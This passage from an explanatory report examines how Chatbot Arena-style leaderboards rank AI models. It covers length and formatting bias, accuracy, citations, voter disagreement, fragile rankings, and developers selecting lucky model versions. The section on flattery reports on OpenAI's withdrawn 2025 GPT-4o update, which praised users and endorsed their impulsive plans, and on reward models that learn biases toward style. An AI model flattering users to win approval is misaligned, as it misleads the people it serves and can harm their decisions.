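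A regression can separate the effect of answer length from model strength because the gap in length between two models varies from prompt to prompt. If model A does better against model B on the prompts where A writes more, the difference is treated as an effect of length. With this adjustment, scores fall for models that usually write long answers and rise for terse ones.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles, and A's answers are one standard deviation longer. The natural logarithm of A's odds of winning is 0.405. If the weight for length is 0.249, length accounts for 0.249 of that total and strength for the remaining 0.156. Adjusting for length reduces A's lead from 70 Elo points to 27, and A would be expected to win 54% of battles in which both answers were equally long.

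### From the 2024 experiment to the current default

The weight of 0.249 comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced the method on Chatbot Arena. Users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS added four features to the ranking model: length, headings, lists and bold text. It used relative differences, so 20 extra words count for much more between two short answers than between two long ones.

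Length had by far the largest effect. The weights for lists, headings and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When the team left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. With all four features included, the top model stayed first, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

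A weight of 0.249 on length equals 43 Elo points, more than the recent gap between first and tenth place on Text Arena. The effect of length may have changed since 2024, but even half of it would be enough to reorder models that close together.

In 2025 Arena added emoji and tone to the features its rankings adjust for, using a Gemini model to classify the tone of each reply. Very positive replies won 64% of battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. After the adjustment, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model fell. Meta had customised the Llama model to appeal to voters, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025).

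Arena now appears to apply style control to its text ranking by default. In its changelog, Arena treats the plain Bradley-Terry model as an exception, made for Search Arena in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can see how much the adjustment affects a particular model.

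### What 137,293 French votes show

Zilinskas and colleagues ran a broader test with data from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. They analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which the voter had picked a winner, and ranked 116 models. They measured formatting and length, then added readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. About 11% of the conversations had continued after the vote, so they removed the text that came after it.

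The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it exceeds the other answer by one standard deviation in a feature. The last column uses the 127,092 battles with complete measurements.

| Feature | Feature on its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
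| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

These are changes in odds, so they look larger than the changes in the chance of winning. In an even match, a 19% increase in odds raises that chance from 50% to 54%, and an 11% increase raises it to 53%. The figures also don't measure the effect of bolding one more word.

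Most of the formatting estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with many headings usually has more bold text and more words, so the equation divides the estimated effect among them. The estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety changed least when the researchers altered the analysis. They measured variety as the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on an answer's length. Names and technical terms can raise this share, but variety still raised the odds by 13.3% when the researchers left out capitalised words.

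A one-standard-deviation advantage in length raised an answer's odds of winning by 44.6% when the answers were shorter than the median, but by 6.3% when they were longer. This may be because voters want a complete answer but have little use for extra text.

Bold text also had a weaker link with votes in longer conversations. In the full analysis, it raised the odds by 15.8% when the user voted after one request, but by only 3.1% after two or more. The effect of vocabulary variety barely changed. Perhaps voters rely less on visual cues once they have seen more of a model's work. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of voters may differ in other ways.

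The adjustments changed some models' rankings a lot. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. With all the adjustments, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48. Compar:IA's public leaderboard adjusts for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, it ranked GPT-5.3 first, up from 47th in the raw ranking, and Mistral Medium 28th, down from 2nd.

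Yet presentation hardly helps to predict individual votes. The equation with formatting predicted the winner of 63.5% of battles, and adding length and language raised this only to 64.2%. Presentation can affect rankings more than individual votes because a model that regularly uses heavy formatting gets the same small advantage in thousands of battles, and many models have similar scores.

### The adjusted ranking against outside tests

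If style control removes a bias, adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that don't use votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven such tests. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Outside test | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
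| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven tests, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. These results don't support the idea that style control makes a ranking a better guide to capability. They don't show that it makes the ranking worse either, because none of the differences is large enough to rule out chance.

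The comparison also omits GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two models that moved a long way on the public leaderboard, because the Epoch index had no matching scores for them. The index did cover Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Style control moved Flash from 5th to 12th and Pro from 15th to 27th, so Flash, the weaker model, stayed ahead.

The formatting adjustment slightly raised the correlation with LMArena's rankings in all four comparisons. Those rankings also come from votes, and the improvements could again have been due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and the adjusted ranking, which seems right because nobody has shown that either is more accurate.

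### Whether style is a bias or a help

Anna, the homeowner, wasn't told when her tax break would run out. If one model added a paragraph about that deadline and another added an equally long paragraph of pleasantries, both might win more votes. An equation that contains only votes and word counts would deduct the same amount for the useful paragraph as for the padding.

Style control can take credit away from a model for working carefully, a problem LMSYS acknowledged in 2024. In its example, writing out the steps of a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Collecting more votes of the same kind can't solve this, because a vote for padding and a vote for thoroughness are recorded the same way.

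Some of the French data suggest that voters reward formatting where it is useful. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on coding requests but lowered them by 6.1% on writing requests. Bold text helped with summaries and advice but not with translations, where there is little reason to emphasise anything. These figures depend on a rough keyword classification of the prompts, which the researchers call exploratory.

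More worryingly, the link between bold text and votes was strongest for politics (63.7%), law (43.9%) and health (36.0%), and weakest for education (15.0%). Many people can't check a legal or medical answer, so they may be judging it by how organised it looks. But bold text can also make a legal answer more useful, for example by highlighting a deadline. The smaller subject groups also have wide margins of error, so their exact order means little.

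An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing the presentation while keeping the content the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to make answers longer, vaguer, more flattering or more jargon-filled, or to turn them into lists. For each of these five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority verdict was used. The rewriting was imperfect, but the experiment is closer to a fair test than any analysis of past votes.

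On average, people slightly disliked the added features, with a correlation of −0.12 between the amount of a feature and their choices, though lists seem to have been an exception. Padding therefore doesn't appear to win votes on its own, which makes it more likely that long answers on Arena win partly because of what they contain. However, the questions were mostly short and the judges hadn't written them, so Arena's users might react differently.

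Bharadwaj and colleagues found a much stronger bias in reward models, AI systems trained on human choices to predict which answer people will prefer. The models' correlation with the added features was +0.36. In the training data, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and a model trained on such data can turn this moderate tendency into a consistent preference. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, its AutoEvals have used reward models based on users' votes to rank models since July 2026. The experiment didn't test Arena's reward models, but they could have the same bias.

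The adjusted ranking estimates how models would compare if their answers were equally long and similarly formatted. This is useful to a company that will put the text into its own template. But someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use will see the model's own headings and bold text, so they may reasonably prefer the raw ranking even if the adjustment is perfect.

### Whether accurate answers win

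Arena says that rewarding style is "not an incorrect thing to do", since communication is part of a good chat. It worries more that polish may hide mistakes. Two projects from 2026 examined this by checking the accuracy of answers that people had voted on.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used English-language battles from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. They had an AI judge, GLM 5.2, score the accuracy of more than 250,000 answers from 0 to 10, then fitted a statistical model to 115,396 votes. The model included accuracy, thirteen features of style and content, and the identity of each AI model, and it allowed voters' tastes to differ.

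Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, but mainly when an answer was bad. With everything else equal, an average voter would choose an answer scoring 7 for accuracy over one scoring 3 in 73% of cases, but a perfect answer over one scoring 7 in only 57%. An answer one standard deviation longer, which is roughly three times as long judging by the spread of lengths in the data, would win 60% of the time.

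The published estimates imply that extra length, whether thoroughness or padding, can make up for a small error with voters but usually not a serious one. The extra length adds 0.39 on the model's logarithmic scale, and a drop in accuracy from a perfect score to 7 subtracts 0.29, so the longer, less accurate answer would win slightly more than half the time. If its accuracy dropped to 3, that would subtract 1.3, and it would win only about 29% of the time.

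This seriously weakens Surge AI's claim that voters simply pick whichever answer looks better. It does less to weaken the wider case for expert review, because an AI judge can also miss hidden errors. When a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rescored a sample, the two judges put an estimated 81% of answers in the same accuracy band (low, middle or high). They often disagreed about the middle of the scale, where a specialist's opinion would be most useful.

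In July 2026, Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. AI search agents checked over 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. In Text Arena, the average answer contained 5 claims that the agents could check on the web, and 87% of such claims were true, which means there were about two false claims in every three answers. In Search Arena, the average answer contained nearly 10 such claims, and 89% were true, which means there was about one false claim per answer.

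Models that voters preferred were only slightly more factual than others, and Arena calls voter preference and factuality "largely orthogonal", or nearly unrelated. When Arena gave factuality more weight, most of the models ranked highest by voters lost points. OpenAI's and xAI's models held steady or gained, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell.

This result and that of Fradkin and colleagues can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. In their data, differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and the rest was between answers from the same model. Every model gives some bad answers, so voters can punish those answers without greatly widening the gaps between models' scores. The measures also differ, because the AI judge scored the whole answer, while Arena's agents checked only objective claims they could verify on the web.

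Arena's fact-checking is itself biased towards answers that say less. An answer with nine true claims and one false one loses on factuality to an answer with a single true claim. A model that makes no claims ties with a truthful opponent and beats an untruthful one. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checks "very pedantic", and Arena gives them a weight of only 25% in the ranking so that unhelpful models can't reach the top. Arena chose that weight, and a tax adviser might want a much higher one.

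### Citations in Search Arena

Citations should help voters check an answer, but they can also make it look reliable to people who never open them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied votes on models that can search the web. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries. Only about a fifth of the requests were simple factual questions.

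Users preferred answers with more citations. They also preferred longer answers, although length mattered less than half as much for factual questions. To check whether the citations supported the claims attached to them, the researchers had an AI system read the cited pages for about 800 conversations and classify each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it.

Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29 in the style-control equation. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Most voters evidently either didn't open the links or didn't penalize an answer for irrelevant pages. But answers that make many claims tend to have more citations of every kind, so some of the advantage may come from their thoroughness.

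Voters also favoured answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media, and were less likely to choose those that cited Wikipedia. This preference may have been reasonable, since many of the questions were about current events and the rejected answers sometimes relied on a long, general article when the user needed recent news.

A smaller experiment suggests that voters notice the benefits of search even without citations. Miroyan and colleagues placed two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general text arena, one with web search and one without, and hid the citations. Across 544 battles, users showed no clear preference overall, but they significantly preferred the version with search on factual questions, probably because it gave more precise names, dates and figures.

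To check that users weren't voting at random, the researchers asked three experts to judge 100 battles. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random votes. With so few battles, the margin of error is at least nine points. Excluding ties also removes the battles in which either the users or the experts saw no real difference.

An agreement rate of 68% doesn't show whether users or experts were right when they disagreed. If every question had a better answer, and users and experts each found it 80% of the time independently, they would agree in 68% of cases. The rate would be the same if experts were always right and users were right 68% of the time. Miroyan and colleagues add that only the person who wrote the prompt knows what it was for, so some disagreements may not be errors on either side.

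### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, differs from formatting because it changes what the answer says about the user. A model that tells someone their weak business plan is brilliant may win their vote because of the praise that harms them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people say they want accurate and honest assistants but, in the moment, reward those that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan would rather judge advice on a business plan by whether the business succeeds than by whether the owner liked the advice.

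The experimental evidence is milder. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and produced more and less flattering answers to each. People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. But the people were rating replies to someone else's opinion, and they may find praise for their own opinions harder to resist.

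Arena's figures on tone don't show whether voters reward flattery either, because a cheerful answer isn't necessarily a flattering one. Positive replies did well in Arena's raw comparisons, but Fradkin and colleagues found almost no effect after accounting for accuracy, length and the other features. A positive tone alone would win about 51% of battles.

The clearest case of user approval misleading a developer comes from ChatGPT rather than a leaderboard. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that praised users excessively and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In its account of the episode, it said that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery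 in check.

Before the release, the small group of users who tried OpenAI's update seemed to like it, and its scores on standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. This is a point in favour of expert review, although the experts couldn't name the problem.

A thumbs-up on ChatGPT differs from an Arena vote because the user sees one answer and knows which company made it. But in both cases, people give their approval right after reading, before they have acted on the advice or grown tired of the praise. Users objected loudly to the GPT-4o update within days, after seeing how it behaved over repeated conversations. Arena voters have less chance to notice such a pattern because the site draws a new pair of models for the next request.

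## Whether there is one ranking to find

Even if all Arena voters checked the facts and ignored bold text and flattery, they might still disagree about which model is best. A programmer and a novelist want different things from an answer, and neither is mistaken. A leaderboard combines their votes into a single ranking, which is useful only if voters would rank the models in roughly the same order.

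### What one score per model assumes

The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model one strength and predicts the outcome of each battle from the two models' strengths. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that this prediction doesn't depend on who is voting. It doesn't depend on the prompt either, so model A is predicted to have the same chance of beating model B whether the voter is a student asking about grammar or an engineer repairing a server.

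The formula also rules out cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula gives A the highest strength and predicts that A usually beats C. Rock, paper and scissors form a cycle, so the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts a toss-up between any two of them.

No large set of votes will fit these assumptions exactly. The misfit matters in practice if it is big enough to change the order of the models people are choosing between.

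### How a change of voters can reverse the order

If programmers prefer model A to model B in 70% of their battles, while people writing letters prefer B in 70% of theirs, the overall result depends on how many battles each group contributes.

| Share of battles from programmers | A's overall win rate | A's lead in Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | −28 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 54% | +28 |
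| 100% | 70% | +147 |

If the programmers' share rises from 40% to 60%, model A goes from 28 points behind to 28 points ahead, even though neither the models nor anyone's preferences have changed. That 56-point swing is more than twice the recent gap between first and tenth place on Text Arena. The same would happen if the same voters began to ask more programming questions.

Programmers favour A by 147 points and letter writers favour B by the same margin. The average describes neither group, and collecting more votes wouldn't change that.

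Readers can't tell from the win rate alone whether voters fall into two groups. If A beats B in 60% of battles, every voter may lean slightly towards A, or 60% of voters may always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. In the first case A is a sensible choice for anybody, while in the second it is the wrong choice for 40% of voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* gives an example with six models where two differently divided populations produce the same pairwise results and therefore the same Bradley-Terry ranking.

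### The Borda count and the third model

When voters disagree, the computer still finds a best-fitting set of strengths. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that these strengths rank the options by Borda count. In a Borda election, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter places below it. On a leaderboard, the equivalent score is the sum of a model's win rates against all the other models.

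*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the result with a short proof. The best-fitting strengths make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If all pairs have met equally often, the stronger of two models has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. Ranking by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking by average win rate. Arena's pairs don't all have the same number of votes, but Arena gives less weight to pairs that meet often, which moves its ranking toward the order by average win rate.

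A score averaged over opponents depends on which opponents are included. Suppose A beats B in 52% of battles. With only these two on the board, A leads by 14 points. Then an older model, C, joins. B beats C in 75% of battles, but A beats it in only 55%, perhaps because C is good at something A does badly. If all three pairs meet equally often, A's average win rate is 53.5% and B's is 61.5%. B now leads by 38 points in the fitted scores, which imply that it beats A about 55% of the time, although it actually wins 48%.

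Voters in this example prefer A to each of the other two, but A comes second. If C is retired, A returns to first place. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, count this effect among the main objections to Bradley-Terry leaderboards. The effect also gives developers a reason to consider which weaker models they enter alongside their best one.

If the one-strength assumption were true, a new entrant could change the order of two others only through luck. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this assumption, adding a copy of an existing model changes any other model's chance of coming first by only a limited amount. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes would halve it. In the example, by contrast, C's effect would persist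 however many people voted.

Real leaderboards change when a model is removed. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, removed the most influential of 64 models from a published set of Chatbot Arena votes, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it. Twenty-eight other models changed rank, one by ten places. But basketball gave a similar result: removing one team and 0.5% of the games moved 27 other teams by up to 13 places. Basketball games have real winners, so a reshuffle doesn't prove that judges disagree. It may only mean that many competitors are so close that any change in the data will reorder them.

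### Languages, topics and ages

Better evidence of disagreement comes from splitting the votes into groups. Khalaf and colleagues grouped Arena votes by the language of the prompt, the only information about voters' backgrounds in the published data. For each pair of models, they calculated the chance that two different language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would prefer different models. For the five most disputed pairs, this was 42% to 47%. Voters writing in English usually preferred one model, while those writing in languages such as Chinese, Polish and Russian preferred the other. For example, Claude Opus 4 Thinking was stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the groups writing in other languages favoured Flash.

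Those are the five worst cases among a great many pairs, and some of the language groups are small, so a typical pair is probably much less disputed.

Rankings also differ by subject. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 into 53 topics and compared the ranking of models within each topic to the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for questions about servers and storage, but it fell to 0.76 for quick facts, 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

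Some of this variation must be noise. The average topic had about 2,600 votes spread over 53 models, or roughly 70 wins and losses per model, excluding ties. A win rate based on 70 battles has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, enough to change the order of similar models. But noise doesn't explain all of the variation, because topic matters a lot for at least a few models. MiniMax-M1, for example, won 138 battles on mathematics and lost 30, ranking first in that subject but nineteenth overall.

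The mix of topics on Arena is also unusual. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. A company that wants a model for customer letters is reading a ranking based heavily on programmers' votes.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) builds a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. For 80 of them, the correlation with the overall ranking was below 0.50, and the lowest was −0.547. The paper concludes that many users have fundamentally different preferences, but it has too little data per user to support that. Someone who votes 50 times on 20 models sees each model about five times. Rankings based on so few battles would differ widely from the overall one, and sometimes correlate negatively with it, even if all users had identical tastes.

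Researchers need to know who the voters are to find out who disagrees with whom. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, an arena that recruits voters by age, ethnicity and politics. It comes from Prolific, which supplies paid research participants and so has an interest in showing that unpaid volunteers are a poor sample. The 23,404 participants lived in Britain or the United States and belonged to 22 demographic groups. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. The researchers then weighted the results to match the census.

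Age divided the participants most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Noise would shift ranks in all three comparisons and may explain nearly all of the political and ethnic differences. The age difference is about twice as large, so it probably reflects a real difference between age groups.

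HUMAINE also found agreement about the top model, though. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It was also first when participants judged reasoning, communication, adaptiveness and trust separately. Lower down, the order depended more on which quality was being judged. Grok-3, for example, was second for reasoning and eighth for communication.

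Weighting votes to match the census makes the mix of voters explicit, but somebody still has to choose that mix. A census-weighted ranking suits a government that wants a chatbot for the whole population, but the results for young people would be more useful to a school.

### Cycles in the vote data

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looks for cycles in 15,001 Arena votes with a winner, covering 74 pairs of models. Since a few cycles will appear by chance, the paper compares the real votes with 2,000 artificial sets generated from a Bradley-Terry model. Fewer than 1% of the artificial sets were as cyclic as the real one, so the one-strength rule is almost certainly false for these votes.

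*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports a cycle in Chatbot Arena's votes on tasks with images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. If those win rates were close to 50%, chance could have produced this cycle. But an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro beat every other model in the same data. Every set of results tested in the paper had one model that beat all the others, even when the models below it formed cycles.

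The violations also seem to be small. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that the rule fails on Arena for models that give similar answers, but that more flexible formulas, which allow cycles, predict new votes almost no better than Bradley-Terry. A single order is therefore a reasonable summary of how the average battle will go. It is least reliable for models ranked next to each other, because a small error in the formula's fit can change their order.

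### Choosing a set of winners

Some researchers would rather do without a single ranking. Khalaf and colleagues start from a method called a maximal lottery, which assigns each model a probability of being chosen. The probabilities are set so that a model drawn from the lottery wins, on average, at least half its battles against any rival. If one model beats all the others, it gets 100%. In rock, paper, scissors, each option gets a third. Adding a copy of an existing model splits that model's share and leaves the other models' shares unchanged.

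One weakness of the method is that a small change in who votes can greatly change the result, as an example from the paper shows. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80% to 20%, which creates a cycle. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 overall and the lottery picks it every time. If they cast 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery picks each of the two about half the time. Bradley-Terry is barely affected and ranks model 3 last in both cases, because model 3 loses so heavily to model 2.

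Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a "robust lottery", which sets each model's probability of being picked to give the best result for whichever group does worst. On Arena data divided by language, the ordinary lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one split the probability among four models from Google, DeepSeek, Meta and Anthropic. On votes set aside for testing, the robust lottery raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served.

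A lottery over models would suit a service that can send different requests to different models. Someone who wants one subscription can't use a lottery, and would learn more from a ranking based on the preferences of people with similar needs.

### Rankings that turn on a handful of votes

First place can depend on a few votes even when one ranking fits everyone. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, wrote a program that searches for the votes with the most influence on a ranking. Deleting two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes swapped the top two models, both previews of GPT-4. In those two votes, one of the previews had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets affect the fitted scores more than losses to an equally strong model, because the formula gives them a low probability.

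Oyarhoseini and colleagues applied the same tests to public votes, expert judgements and sports results. They looked for the fewest results they would have to delete or reverse to change who came first.

| Data | Who decides the winner | Comparisons | Deletions needed | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 57,477 | 5 (0.01%) | 3 |
| Vision Arena | Public | 29,849 | 50 (0.17%) | 25 |
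| WebDev Arena | Public | 10,501 | 179 (1.70%) | 12 |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 46 |
| NBA basketball | Game result | 109,892 | 24 (0.02%) | 15 |
| ATP tennis | Match result | 278 | 6 (2.16%) | 3 |

These counts are upper limits, since a better search may find a smaller set. Huang and colleagues needed 2 deletions rather than 5 for Chatbot Arena, and 18 rather than 179 for WebDev Arena.

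The expert judgements look much more robust than most of the crowd votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions may be the reason. That is possible, but a larger gap between the top two models could also explain it. MT-Bench compared only six models, and GPT-4 was well ahead of Claude-v1 in second place. On a board with 64 models, the top two are likely to be closer. The basketball results support this simpler explanation, because first place there was nearly as fragile as on Chatbot Arena even though judges' opinions don't decide who wins a game.

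The percentages also make the result look more alarming than it is. In 10,000 battles against equals, luck alone will typically raise or lower a model's number of wins by about 50. A lead that disappears when two votes are deleted was never meaningful, and readers should already have known from the published margins of error that the models were tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that moving one model above another by more than the margins of error took 13 times as many changes, on average, as simply swapping them. In the Chatbot Arena data, deleting 2 votes swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, while a clear reversal took 19.

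Nineteen votes is still very few, but these are the most damaging ones that a computer could find. Deleting votes at random barely affected the order. Even 30 reversals chosen to do the most harm left about 99% of pairs of models in the same order. The fragility therefore matters mostly to people who care about exact ranks, such as a company that wants to advertise being first.

Many votes also contain almost no information about quality. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The answers were often nearly identical, but users still picked a winner 79% of the time. Such votes should roughly cancel out across a whole leaderboard, but they can easily decide the order of two closely matched models.

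### The same models, judged more harshly

Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen and colleagues found this by tracking models that stayed the same, either dated versions that developers promise not to alter or models whose files are public. The analysis covers 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. The table shows how verdicts on the same pair changed from month to month.

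| Verdict on the same pair | Monthly change, May 2023 to August 2024 | Monthly change, January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share when one answer wins | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

Over those months of 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share of the votes with a winner changed by between −1.9 and +1.9 points, which is consistent with no change. In 2023, however, the stronger model's share dropped by as much as 9 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and then levelled off from December. The later pattern deserves more weight because 92% of the votes date from 2024.

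Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the harsher verdicts. The rise continued between changes to the website, so new page designs don't explain it. Voters who stayed for at least a month grew harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the arrival of fussier voters doesn't fully explain it either. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rate was 2.30 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote, so people seem to have raised their standards by using AI elsewhere. Seeing a strong model did not make voters harsher in the next battle.

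The most likely explanation is that people got used to better AI. Over the period, the average model on Chatbot Arena improved by 245 points, enough to win about 80% of its battles against the average model at the start. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%). The data can't show whether voters demanded more or just became better at spotting faults, but either change would make an unchanged model look worse.

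Chen and colleagues had expected the ranking to hold, because people need a standard in mind to call two answers bad but not to choose the better one. The ranking could still have changed, because higher standards also affect which battles end with a winner, and the stronger model might usually have won the battles that dropped out. The steady share in 2024 is therefore good evidence for relying on comparisons. It is also somewhat reassuring about the changing mix of voters, since on average the preference for the stronger model held steady while hundreds of thousands of people came and went. However, an average over many pairs can hide pairs that moved in opposite directions.

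Rising standards can still change the gaps between Arena scores. The older rule counts a vote that both models are bad as half a win for each, which pulls their scores together. Suppose the stronger model takes two thirds of the votes with a winner. If the share of votes with a winner falls from 64% to 50%, its lead shrinks from about 75 points to about 58, even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better. The order stays the same as long as all pairs are affected alike.

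Absolute ratings have no such protection. A company that had tracked how often users accepted each model's answers would have concluded that 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models were getting worse, even though the models had not changed.

Experts' standards may well rise too. An editor who has spent a year reading good AI drafts may reject one that would have impressed her before. A written rubric should reduce the problem for specific facts, such as a notice period, but not for judgments about whether the writing is clear or the analysis thorough. If Epoch's graders were stricter in November than in October, GPT-6.2 Astra's 65% would represent better work than the 65% they had given GPT-6 Astra.

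Organisers can check whether judges' standards have changed by mixing old work in with the new. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in strictness from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracted it from the results for the model they were studying. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An expert panel could regrade a few of last year's reports without knowing which they were. If the old reports scored five points lower, the panel would know that its standard had risen by about that much.

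Whether to correct for the change depends on what the rating is for. Someone measuring technical progress needs a fixed standard, and so should add the five points back. A publisher deciding whether readers will accept an AI-written guide needs today's standard, because those readers have also become harder to please.

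## Whether a ranking survives the effort to win it

Developers have reasons to try to raise their ranking on Arena, since a high place can bring publicity, customers and investment. The honest way to climb is to build a model that people prefer. A developer can also gain by choosing which of its scores to publish, and someone could try to rig the votes.

### The best of many tries

Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model on Arena and releases the one with the highest score. Every score includes some luck, and since the versions are equally good, the released version scored highest only by chance.

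The size of this effect depends on how many versions the developer tests and how many votes each one gets. For n votes per version, near even odds,

average inflation = k × 347 / √n

Here 347/√n is the standard error of a score, about half its 95% margin of error. The number k is the average highest value among random draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per version. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

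| Equally good versions tested | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Versions differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer also selects for real improvement. If the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points and each version gets 3,000 votes, the winner will score about 24 points above the average version. About 17 of those points are real and 7 are luck. New votes on the released model will gradually remove the 7 points but not the 17. On average, a developer that tests only one version gets neither the real gain nor the lucky one.

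### Private tests before Llama 4

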